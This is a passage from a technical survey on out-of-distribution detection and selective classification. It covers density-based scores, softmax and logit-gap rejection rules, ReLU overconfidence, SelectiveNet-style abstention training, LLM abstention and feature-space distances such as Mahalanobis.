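### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

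Even a perfect density model would not settle which inputs are outliers, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They start from a principle that whether something is an outlier should not depend on how we write it down. A picture stays the same picture if we store it in another format that loses no information, but its density changes. For an invertible function $f$ on a line,

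$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

because stretching a region spreads the same probability more thinly. Now let $f$ be the cumulative distribution function $F$, which gives the share of inputs below $x$. Its slope at $x$ is the density $p_X(x)$, so the new density is

$$p_Z(F(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{p_X(x)} = 1$$

The new coordinate is simply the input's rank, as a fraction between 0 and 1. Applied to the earlier example of two normal classes with means of −1 and +1, it gives:

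| Input $x$ | Density | New coordinate $F(x)$ | New density | Probability that the best label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.0000007 | 0.99999986 | 1 | 0.000006 |

A density threshold in the new coordinate must accept all three inputs or reject all three. Chow's rule makes the same decisions as before, because changing the coordinate doesn't change each input's label probabilities.

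The construction also works for images. It replaces each coordinate in turn with its rank given the earlier ones, $z_i = F(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$. This map scales volume by the product of the conditional densities, which is $p(x)$, so the density again becomes 1 everywhere. The proof assumes that the original density is positive on a convex region. Checking for typicality doesn't help, because every input now has exactly the average log-density.

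Le Lan and Dinh go further and show that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. To give each $x$ a chosen density $s(x)$, use

$$f(x) = \int^{x} \frac{p_X(t)}{s(t)}\,dt$$

Suppose the inputs have one coordinate and density $p_X$, and let $s(x)$ be the positive value we want the density to take at the point $x$ is mapped to. A change of coordinates $f$ with slope $p_X/s$ achieves this, because the new density is $p_X$ divided by the slope, which equals $s$. With more than one coordinate, it is enough to change one of them. There is also a proof that a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training a network so that its outputs follow a standard normal distribution therefore doesn't determine which inputs end up in the tails.

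Ordinary choices of coordinates matter too, not just contrived ones. Camera files, for example, commonly store brightness on a curved scale, roughly like a square root. If we replace each pixel's brightness $v$, on a scale from 0 to 1, with its square root, the density is multiplied by $2\sqrt{v}$ for each value, which is 0.2 at a brightness of 0.01 and 1.8 at 0.81. Over 3,072 values, a uniform image at 0.81 gains a factor of about $10^{2931}$ over one at 0.01, far more than the density gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

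Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their argument applies only to continuous inputs. Stored pixels take one of 256 values, and renaming those values doesn't change their probabilities. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to these discrete values and still gives house numbers the higher probability, so the choice of coordinates can't fully explain the paradox. However, the probabilities do depend on how finely someone chooses to divide the brightness scale.

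The ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ avoids the problem but requires specifying $p_{\text{out}}$. Zhang and colleagues prove that some assumption about the outliers is unavoidable, because for essentially any score computed from a single input, there are outlier distributions on which the score does no better than chance.

### Repairs to the density score

The typicality test of Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, rejects densities that are too high as well as too low. For a single input, it rejects when

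$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| > \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training set, and held-out familiar data determine $\epsilon$. The test can also average over a batch of inputs. It detected the outliers in several of the difficult pairs of data sets, but the results for a given pair varied drastically between generative models. Batches are of little use to a selective classifier, which normally has to decide about each input separately.

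The test can't detect outliers whose densities are typical. In the standard normal example, an input with one coordinate at 55.4 and the others at 0 has the typical density. It would pass, even though ordinary samples hardly ever have a coordinate above 5.

Likelihood ratios divide the model's density by that of a background model. In the version by Ren and colleagues, the background model is trained on corrupted images, so that features common to most images roughly cancel. Serrà and colleagues instead correct for complexity by using an ordinary image compressor. If the compressor needs $L(x)$ bits to store the image, the score is

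$$\log_2 p(x) + L(x)$$

Suppose the compressor needs 5 bits per pixel value for CIFAR-10 and 3 for SVHN. With Glow's figures, the scores per value are about 1.5 and 0.6, so CIFAR-10 again scores higher. The score is also a likelihood ratio, with $2^{-L(x)}$ as the background density.

Kamkari and colleagues keep the plain density but add a second threshold. Their method rejects an input if its density is low, or if its density is high but its local intrinsic dimension is low. For a flow, they estimate this dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to $z$ noticeably changes the image. They compared the methods using the same trained flow and the same diffusion model throughout. (CelebA contains celebrity faces.)

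| Score | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN outliers | CIFAR-10 model, CelebA outliers | SVHN model, CIFAR-10 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, density | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Flow, complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Flow, likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Flow, density and dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion, density | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion, reconstruction error | 0.876 | 0.630 | 0.984 |
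| Diffusion, density and dimension | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 |

The last column shows that plain density works very well when the outliers are more complex than the training images, and that both older corrections made it worse. A user who doesn't know what outliers to expect can't tell whether a correction will help. The method with two thresholds does well whether the outliers are more or less complex, but its AUROC assumes the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate. Finding that pair requires examples of the outliers, so performance in practice would probably be lower. Even with the best pair, its AUROC on faces is only about 0.65.

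Flows do better on tabular data, where Kirichenko and colleagues found that they assigned higher density to familiar inputs than to unfamiliar ones. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines the reason. The paradox is therefore mainly a concern for images and similar raw inputs.

### Diffusion models and recent results

Diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, learn to remove noise from images and generate new ones starting from pure noise. One can also calculate a density by treating them as continuous flows. The table shows that this density fails on house numbers as badly as the flow's does.

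Many methods use denoising instead. They add noise to an input, have the model remove it, and measure how far the reconstruction is from the original. The model should reconstruct familiar images more accurately. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out that it sometimes reconstructs outliers as well as familiar images or better, much as a flow can predict the pixels of images it was not trained on. They add a measure of how sensitive the network's intermediate features are, and report an average AUROC about 6 percentage points above the strongest earlier methods.

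*SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) uses the slope and curvature of the log-density, which a diffusion model supplies more directly than the density itself. For a standard normal in 3,072 dimensions, the squared length of the slope averages 3,072 over samples but is 0 at the origin, while the curvature is the same everywhere. Comparing the two can therefore expose an input too close to the peak. The method needs about a tenth as many network passes as earlier ones and is nearly as accurate as the best. It would still miss the input with a single coordinate at 55.4, where slope and curvature both have their typical values.

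*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises earlier fixes for reducing everything a generative model has learned to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the responses from many parts of the model, but it tests batches rather than single inputs.

### Finding outliers is not the same as finding errors

These AUROC figures measure how well a score separates one data set from another, not how well it separates a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones on familiar inputs. A score that does the first well can be of little help with the second. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers and the classifier gets 10% of the rest wrong. All 100 outliers count as errors, along with 990 familiar inputs. A perfect outlier detector would lower the error rate on accepted inputs only from 10.9% to 10%. If half the inputs were outliers, the same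 detector would lower it from 55% to 10%.

Pixel density may even rank familiar inputs in the wrong order. The highest densities Nalisnick and colleagues found for their CIFAR-10 model were for images of a single uniform colour (0.589 bits per dimension), which contain no object to classify. Fading a photograph towards grey also raises its density while making the object harder to see, so a density threshold could accept washed-out photographs and reject clear ones.

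One could instead train a separate generative model for each class and use Bayes' theorem to get label probabilities. Errors shared by all the class models would cancel, but the remaining errors would have to be tiny. An error of 0.001 bits per dimension in one class's model adds up to about 3 bits over 3,072 values, enough to change the odds between two labels by a factor of eight. For comparison, the small Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained and the larger original differ by 0.11 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

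There is some evidence that low density can identify mistakes on familiar inputs, but it comes from the density of a classifier's internal features rather than of pixels. Shao, Song and Ermon (*Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, 2020) fitted a generative model to these features and found that errors, including those on the ordinary test set, tended to occur where the model assigned a low probability. Because the features come from a network trained to classify, their density can reflect differences between classes that pixel density largely ignores.

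## How well does a network's own output tell it when to abstain?

A classification network can use its learned features for rejection without a separate density model. Its last layer turns them into one number per class, and the simplest rejection rules compare a summary of those numbers with a threshold. These rules take almost no extra computation, and more elaborate methods have not reliably outperformed them on inputs similar to the training data. Their main weakness is that they can assign extremely high confidence to inputs far from any training data.

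### What the last layer computes

Let $\phi(x)$ be the learned features of an input, the vector of activations just before the last layer. The last layer gives each class $k$ a score called a logit:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$$

The network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

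Training raises $p_k$ for the correct class of each example, so these numbers serve as estimates of the label probabilities in Chow's rule.

Each logit is a linear function of the features, so the logits of two classes are equal on a flat surface in feature space, and the difference between them grows in proportion to the distance from that surface. Rejecting inputs with a small difference therefore removes a band of feature space along each decision boundary. The rule rejects inputs inside the band and accepts those outside it, regardless of how many training examples are nearby.

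Using the network's own output to decide when to abstain avoids the empty cells that make partition rules fail. With 512 features and ten classes, the last layer has 5,130 parameters, and 50,000 training images are enough to estimate them reasonably well.

### Four scores from the same logits

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), also called the softmax response, is the largest of the $p_k$. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces its use as a rejection score to papers from 2016 and 2017. MSP remains the standard baseline.

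Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how widely the probabilities spread over the classes, and the classifier abstains when entropy is high. If all errors are equally bad, this can rank inputs incorrectly even when the probabilities are exact. An input with two labels at 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.69. An input with a top label at 0.6 and ten others at 0.04 each has an entropy of 1.59. The classifier would reject the second input first, although its answer for that input is more likely to be right.

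The logit gap is the difference between the two largest logits. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) proposed it for deep networks in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* because MSP's ranking of inputs depends on the scale of the logits. They found the same idea in a 1989 system for reading handwriting.

Dividing all logits by a positive constant, the temperature, never changes the predicted label, but it can change which of two inputs looks safer. This happens, for example, with one input whose logits are (4, 2, 2) and another whose logits are (4, 2.5, −4).

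| Temperature | MSP, input A | MSP, input B | Logit gap, A | Logit gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.671 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.787 | 0.817 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.965 | 0.953 | 4 | 3 |

At temperatures of 2 and 1, MSP is higher for B, because A has two labels close to the top label and B has only one. At 0.5, the closest label contributes most of the sum, and MSP is higher for A. The logit gap is larger for A at all three temperatures. Liang and colleagues prove that as the temperature falls towards zero, MSP and entropy both come to rank inputs by the logit gap. With only two classes, MSP and the gap always give the same order.

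A stable ranking can still be wrong. If the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are the true ones, A has a 21% chance of error and B has an 18% chance. Chow's rule would then reject A first, but the logit gap would reject B first.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with four classes in two dimensions, each a normal cluster with variance 0.15 centred one unit from the origin along a diagonal. Using the centres as weights gives the best possible classifier. The point (1.5, 0.1) lies close to a boundary, and (0.4, 0.4) lies nearer the origin. With the raw logits, MSP is 0.48 for the first point and 0.41 for the second, so it would reject the second first. But the true probability of a correct answer is 0.72 for the first and 0.96 for the second. The logit gap ranks the points correctly, at 0.14 for the first and 0.57 for the second.

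In this example, one scale of the logits is clearly correct, although they argue that no scale is canonical. Multiplying the logits by 1/0.15, or about 6.7, turns the softmax outputs into the true label probabilities, and MSP then makes exactly the same decisions as Chow's rule. Their experiment tried factors of 0.1, 1, 2 and 4, all too small. The logit gap is safer when nobody can check the scale. In this example, thresholding it keeps every accepted input some distance from the boundary, so a small shift in the data won't flip the answer.

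Logit normalisation, from Cattelan and Silva, removes the scale separately for each input. It divides the largest logit by the overall size of that input's logits:

$$\frac{\max_k z_k}{\left(\sum_k |z_k|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The user chooses $p$ with held-out data. Adding a constant to every logit would change this score but not the softmax, so it makes sense to subtract the mean logit first. With $p = 2$, A then scores 0.82 and B scores 0.53 at any temperature. An input with logits (8, 4, 4) would also score 0.82, even though its logit gap is twice as large as A's. The method assumes that the overall size of an input's logits is only weakly related to whether the answer is right, which is reasonable for some networks but not for others.

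### When does MSP give Chow's rule?

With an abstention cost of $c$, a threshold of $1-c$ on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) gives the same decisions as Chow's rule if MSP equals the probability of a correct prediction at every input. The other softmax outputs don't have to be accurate.

Calibration for correctness is a weaker condition. It requires that, among all inputs with an MSP of $s$, a share $s$ of the predictions are right. Suppose a calibrated network gives many inputs an MSP of 0.85, but its predictions are certain to be right for half of them and have only a 70% chance of being right for the other half. With $c = 0.2$, the network answers them all, at an expected loss of 0.15. Chow's rule would reject the second half, for an expected loss of 0.10. Calibration makes $1-c$ the best threshold for a rule that uses only the MSP, but such a rule can't separate inputs with the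 same score.

Calibrating a network and improving its rejection rule are different tasks. A network that is right 90% of the time and whose MSP is always 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for choosing which inputs to reject. A badly calibrated score can still rank inputs perfectly. Liang and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that recent calibration methods can make selective classification worse.

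### Confidence grows far from the data

Most networks of the past decade use the ReLU function, which replaces negative activations with zero, or a close variant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that scaling up almost any input drives such a network's confidence towards 1.

The proof is short. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, and it moves outwards along a straight line. The line can't return to a convex region once it has left, so it eventually stays in one region for good. There the logits are

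$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

for some fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate. If two classes separate at a rate of 0.2 for each unit of $\alpha$ and the constants are equal, the logit gap is 2 at $\alpha = 10$ and 10 at $\alpha = 50$, which gives an MSP of 0.88 and then 0.99995. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical $v_k$ in a region, which practically always holds for a trained network.

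Changing the temperature only changes how far out the input has to be before this happens. The logit gap also grows without limit. The normalised logit settles at a constant that depends on the direction, rather than falling, so none of these scores reliably indicates that the input is far away.

Growing confidence is sometimes justified. In the earlier example of two normal classes on a line, a linear classifier's near-certainty at $x = 6$ is correct unless the input is an outlier.

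Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit helps by scaling up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, each of the four networks they tested still assigned a confidence above 95% to more than 98% of the images.

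Real photographs of unfamiliar classes cause milder problems. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on the house numbers in SVHN. MSP separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.85, far better than the pixel density of a normalising flow did, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would also accept 78% of the SVHN images.

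Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give uniform probabilities on noise images, including the worst variants an optimiser could find near each one. The share of house numbers accepted at the same setting fell from 78% to 12%, with no loss of accuracy on familiar images. The share stayed at about 71% for photographs from CIFAR-100, which look like those in CIFAR-10 but belong to different classes. The training teaches the network to recognise inputs that resemble noise, but most outliers in practice don't. The theorem still applies, so the training moves the overconfident region further away but doesn't remove it.

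### Replacing the last layer with distances

Another response is to change the architecture. A radial basis function (RBF) network builds its logits from bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps shrink towards zero far from all the examples, so every logit approaches zero and the softmax gives each class nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues calculate how far away an input must be for this to happen. With ten classes, bumps of the form $e^{-r^2}$ at distance $r$, and weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two classes, every class probability is within 0.01 of 0.1 once the input is more than about 2.2 units from the nearest training example.

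In raw pixel space, such a network would run into the distance problems of other nearest-neighbour rules. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, therefore apply the idea to learned features. Their last layer computes a distance to each class,

$$d_k(x) = \|A_k^{\top}\phi(x) + b_k\|_p^p$$

where training sets the matrix $A_k$ and the vector $b_k$. With $p = 2$ this is a squared distance to a class centre that counts some directions more than others. The network predicts the class with the smallest distance and rejects the input if even that distance exceeds a threshold. The training loss reduces the distance to the correct class and penalises any wrong class that is closer than a set margin.

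On a toy problem with three classes in two dimensions, an ordinary network that rejected inputs with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) below 0.9 abstained only in narrow strips between the classes and answered confidently in large areas with no data. The deep-RBF network, which used the same hidden layer, also rejected inputs in those areas. The main tests of the deep-RBF network used only MNIST digits, which are much simpler than photographs.

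A distance threshold in feature space catches unfamiliar inputs only if the network maps them far from every class centre. Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the network may instead map such an input into the middle of a class. The rule also accepts ambiguous inputs that lie within the threshold of two class centres at nearly equal distances, so the training loss has to keep the classes far enough apart to make these inputs rare.

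### Training a network to abstain

All these scores come from a classifier trained to classify every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, argue that a network could do better if it were trained with the option to skip some inputs. They compare this to an exam with ten questions, each on a different topic, of which students answer five. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably beat one who studies all ten.

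SelectiveNet has a shared body that computes the features and three small output layers, or heads. The prediction head gives the label. The selection head gives a number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the network answers if it exceeds a threshold. For a target coverage $\kappa$, these two heads minimise

$$\frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + \lambda \max(0,\ \kappa - \bar g)^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$ and $\bar g$ is the average of $g$. The first term is the selective risk. The second is a penalty for answering too few inputs, with $\lambda = 32$ in the experiments.

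Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 0.75. Accepting all four gives an average loss of 0.675. Accepting the three easiest lowers the average to 0.233 and meets the target, so there is no penalty. Accepting only the two easiest lowers it to 0.15, but the penalty for missing the target adds 2, which raises the total to 2.15. Minimizing this total therefore discourages the network from rejecting more examples than the user allows.

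The third head is an auxiliary classifier that learns from all the training examples, and its loss makes up half of the total loss. Without it, the network would concentrate on a subset of examples before learning useful features, and would often choose the wrong subset. Users discard this head after training.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used unlabelled held-out images to set the threshold on $g$, because coverage on new images otherwise missed the target. On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for MSP on a standard network. On photographs of cats and dogs, the error rates were 0.35% and 0.68%. On house numbers at 95% coverage, the two methods' error rates did not differ.

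Their own results give some reason to doubt that the gains come from training for a particular coverage. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 90% coverage had an error rate of 0.79% when used at 80%, at least as good as the 0.86% of the network trained for 80%. A larger mismatch did seem to hurt, since at 70% coverage the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the network trained for 70%.

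Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, add an extra class for abstaining and treat the softmax outputs as a gambler's stakes. The probability on each label is a bet on it, and the probability $p_0$ on the extra class is money held back. If the true label is $y$ and a winning bet pays $o$ times the stake, training maximises the average of

$$\log(o\,p_y + p_0)$$

The logarithm makes losing everything infinitely bad, so a gambler who isn't certain of winning has to hold something back. Suppose $o = 2$, the top label has true probability $q$ above 0.5, and several other labels share the rest. The best strategy is to bet only on the top label and hold back $2(1-q)$, which is 0.2 when $q$ is 0.9 and 0.8 when $q$ is 0.6. A perfectly trained network would therefore rank these inputs in the same order as Chow's rule.

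Trained networks can fall far short of this ideal. A large network may classify nearly all its training images correctly, which leaves few mistakes from which to learn when to abstain. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, blame this for SelectiveNet's poor results at low coverage. Their SYNC loss adds a term to SelectiveNet's loss,

$$\mu\,\big(g(x) - \text{MSP}(x)^{\gamma}\big)^2$$

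which pulls the selection head towards a power of the network's own MSP. The selection head then has something to learn from even on images that the network classifies correctly.

### A better classifier or a better rejection rule?

A selectively trained network can have a lower selective risk because it rejects the right inputs or because it makes fewer mistakes. To separate these effects, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, trained networks with methods such as SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, then replaced the learned abstention score with a threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP). This worked better than the original scores. They concluded that the methods succeeded because they trained a classifier that generalised better, and that their selection mechanisms contributed little.

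Mishra and colleagues repeated the swap on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The table gives error rates at 50% coverage.

| Training method | CIFAR-100, own score | CIFAR-100, MSP | ImageNet-100, own score | ImageNet-100, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 10.38% | 4.18% | 5.51% | 4.51% |
| Deep Gamblers | 13.54% | 4.40% | 18.85% | 6.17% |
| SYNC | 3.96% | 3.52% | 3.25% | 5.60% |

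The first two rows strongly support Feng and colleagues' claim about selection mechanisms. On ImageNet-100, rejecting inputs at random would leave the expected error rate at the network's full-coverage rate of 20.78%, and using the extra class of Deep Gamblers to reject them was barely better. The same network's maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranked the errors far better.

These experiments provide weaker evidence that the three methods produce a better classifier. On ImageNet-100, the error rate at full coverage was 21.8% for an ordinary network and 21.1%, 20.8% and 20.2% for the three methods, in the order of the table. On CIFAR-100, one comparison in the paper shows error rates for SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers about half a point below the ordinary network's 22.3%, but another shows no clear gain, with rates of 22.1% and 22.4%. The comparisons at lower coverage also omit an ordinary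 network with MSP, the baseline that would show whether selective training is worthwhile.

SYNC is an exception to the general finding when tested on ImageNet-100. Its own score had a lower error rate than MSP on any of the three networks, so a learned selection head can help. But its score did no better than MSP on Stanford Cars, and it is sensitive to the power $\gamma$. On CIFAR-100 at 60% coverage, the score's error rate was 6.2% with $\gamma = 0.5$, 8.9% with $\gamma = 1$ and 12.8% with $\gamma = 2.5$.

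Liang and colleagues conclude from the work of Feng and colleagues that comparisons of confidence scores should hold the classifier fixed. SelectiveNet's original tables list the same error rate at full coverage for every method, 6.79% on CIFAR-10, so they don't show whether SelectiveNet's own classifier had improved.

### The same question for language models

Developers also train language models to decline questions they would probably get wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared this abstention training with selective answering, where the model always produces an answer and a separate confidence score decides whether to withhold it. They split the error rate at a given coverage $\kappa$ into parts:

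$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{r_0}{\kappa} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

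Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and withholds 25 answers, 20 of which are wrong. It then makes 20 errors in the 75 answers it gives, a selective risk of 26.7%. The formula gives the same result, with $G_{\text{ans}} = 0$ and $G_{\text{dis}} = 0.8$. If training also raised $G_{\text{ans}}$ to 0.05, the risk would fall to 21.7% even if the model got no better at choosing what to withhold.

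The researchers applied this to TruthRL, which rewards a model with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL models declined to answer wrong. The figure was 59.5% when the original model abstained based on a threshold for its probability of its own answer. But it was 84.6% with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average $G_{\text{ans}}$ of 5.1%.

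Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly and added a confidence score afterwards. At matched coverage, this method's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, although it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. It beat two other methods that train models to abstain by 8.1 and 9.4 points. Users could also adjust its coverage by changing a threshold, whereas TruthRL's coverage hardly changed even after retraining with different rewards for abstaining.

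Training for accuracy often made the models' own confidence signals less reliable. The score that stayed most reliable came from a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. The researchers refitted this classifier after the training.

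## How can a classifier reject by distance or density in learned features?

A network's last layer reduces an input's features to one number per class, and those numbers can be large even when the features are unlike any in the training set. A feature-space rule instead compares the input's features with those of the training examples. It uses the same distances and densities that fail on raw pixels, but they are more likely to work on learned features because training tends to bring the features of same-class inputs close together.

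Most of them follow the same procedure:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Run the training examples through the network and store the features $\phi(x)$ of each one, usually from the layer just before the last.
3. Fit a score to the stored features.
4. Compute the score on held-out examples and choose a threshold, for instance one that gives the desired coverage.
5. For each new input, compute the features and the score, and abstain if the score is below the threshold.

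Only the selection function changes, so the network's labels stay the same. Storage is rarely a problem, since the features of 50,000 images take up about 100 megabytes at 512 features per image and four bytes per feature.

### Comparing the predicted class with its nearest rival

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, check a prediction against a modified nearest-neighbour classifier. Their Trust Score is a ratio of two distances:

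$$T(x) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest example of any other class}}{\text{distance to the nearest example of the predicted class}}$$

If the nearest cat to an input is 1.0 away and the nearest example of any other class is a dog 3.0 away, the score is 3 when the network predicts "cat" and 1/3 when it predicts "dog". A score below 1 means that a nearest-neighbour classifier would have chosen a different label.

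A single bad example could distort this ratio. If a picture of a cat is mislabelled as a dog and lies 0.5 from the input, the score for "cat" drops from 3 to 0.5. To prevent this, the method first measures how far each example is from its 10th nearest neighbour in the same class, and discards the fraction $\alpha$ of each class with the largest distances. The mislabelled cat is probably far from most of the real dogs, so this filter usually removes it.

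Unlike the logit gap, the Trust Score also gives low confidence to inputs far from the training data. Suppose the features are points on a line, with the largest training example of the predicted class at 4 and the largest of the other class at 2. An input at 6 has a score of 4/2 = 2, but an input at 100 has a score of 98/96, or about 1.02. Inputs on the border between two classes also score about 1, so one threshold can reject both kinds.

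Jiang and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. One concerns the filter, which tries to recover the region holding the densest $1-\alpha$ share of a class. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the largest gap between the true region and the estimated one shrinks with the number of examples $n$ like

$$\max\{\,n^{-1/(2D)},\; n^{-1/(2\beta+D)}\,\}$$

where $D$ is the number of coordinates and $\beta$ describes how the density changes near the edge of the region. With $\beta = 1$ and ten coordinates, halving this bound takes about a million times as much data. With 512 features, the multiplier has 309 digits.

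If the features lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions, the rate depends only on the surface's dimension, as in Kpotufe's result for nearest-neighbour regression. For a three-dimensional surface, the multiplier is only 64. This remains true if some examples are noise scattered through all 512 dimensions, as long as their share is smaller than $\alpha$.

The other guarantee, which is about the score itself, assumes that an input relatively close to the dense region of one class is more likely to belong to that class. A high score then means that the network probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means that it probably disagrees. Jiang and colleagues point out that this isn't the same as predicting errors, because even the best possible classifier is often wrong where the labels are mixed.

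In the original experiments, the Trust Score identified correct predictions better than the classifier's own confidence when the features had few or a moderate number of dimensions. High-dimensional features were harder, though distances in later layers of a network generally worked better than distances in earlier ones. Heng and Soh describe the score as ineffective on high-dimensional images. In theory, the score could work on images if their features have a low enough intrinsic dimension, but the theory doesn't establish that they do.

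### Mahalanobis distance

A class may vary a lot in some features and hardly at all in others. Mahalanobis distance, unlike ordinary distance, accounts for this by measuring each deviation relative to how much the training examples vary in that direction. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 3 within each class, another has 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. A deviation of 3 adds 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance in the first feature and 36 in the second.

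Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the features in each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all the classes. The squared distance to class $c$ and the resulting score are

$$D_c^2(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c), \qquad M(x) = -\min_c D_c^2(x)$$

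The method assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution with this shared covariance. The density of class $c$ is then proportional to $e^{-D_c^2/2}$, so ranking inputs by $M(x)$ is the same as ranking them by the largest class density.

This assumption fits well with how a network's last layer works. Expanding the square gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}D_c^2 = \mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi$$

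The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' theorem is used to convert the densities into label probabilities, much as the volume cancels out of nearest-neighbour label probabilities. If the classes are equally common, the result is a softmax layer with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and constants $-\frac{1}{2}\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. The Mahalanobis score keeps the cancelled term, which reflects how far the features are from the training data overall.

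The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a softmax layer can also fit features that aren't normally distributed. Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" be normal. As evidence, they report that choosing the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as the softmax layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. That result is encouraging, but it only tests which class mean is nearest, and a rejection rule also depends on how quickly the density falls away from the mean.

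The full method adds two steps. It changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the score, then recomputes the score. It also takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers, with weights from a logistic regression fitted on validation examples. The table shows how each step affected a network trained on CIFAR-10, with the house numbers in SVHN as outliers. ODIN, an earlier method, also changes the input but uses the softmax output.

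| Score | AUROC | SVHN images rejected when 95% of CIFAR-10 is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.899 | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 0.939 | 54.5% |
| Mahalanobis, changed input | 0.983 | 92.3% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.984 | 91.5% |
| Mahalanobis, both additions | 0.991 | 96.4% |

Plain Mahalanobis distance did better than the softmax baseline but worse than ODIN, so the additions account for much of the final result. Early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and textures, which can help tell house numbers from animals but may have little to do with whether the network labels an animal correctly.

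### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

A class whose features form two separate clusters has a mean in the empty space between them, and the Mahalanobis score is then highest where there are no examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues proposed a score in 2022 that assumes no particular shape. As Heng and Soh describe it, the method scales every feature vector to length 1 and uses

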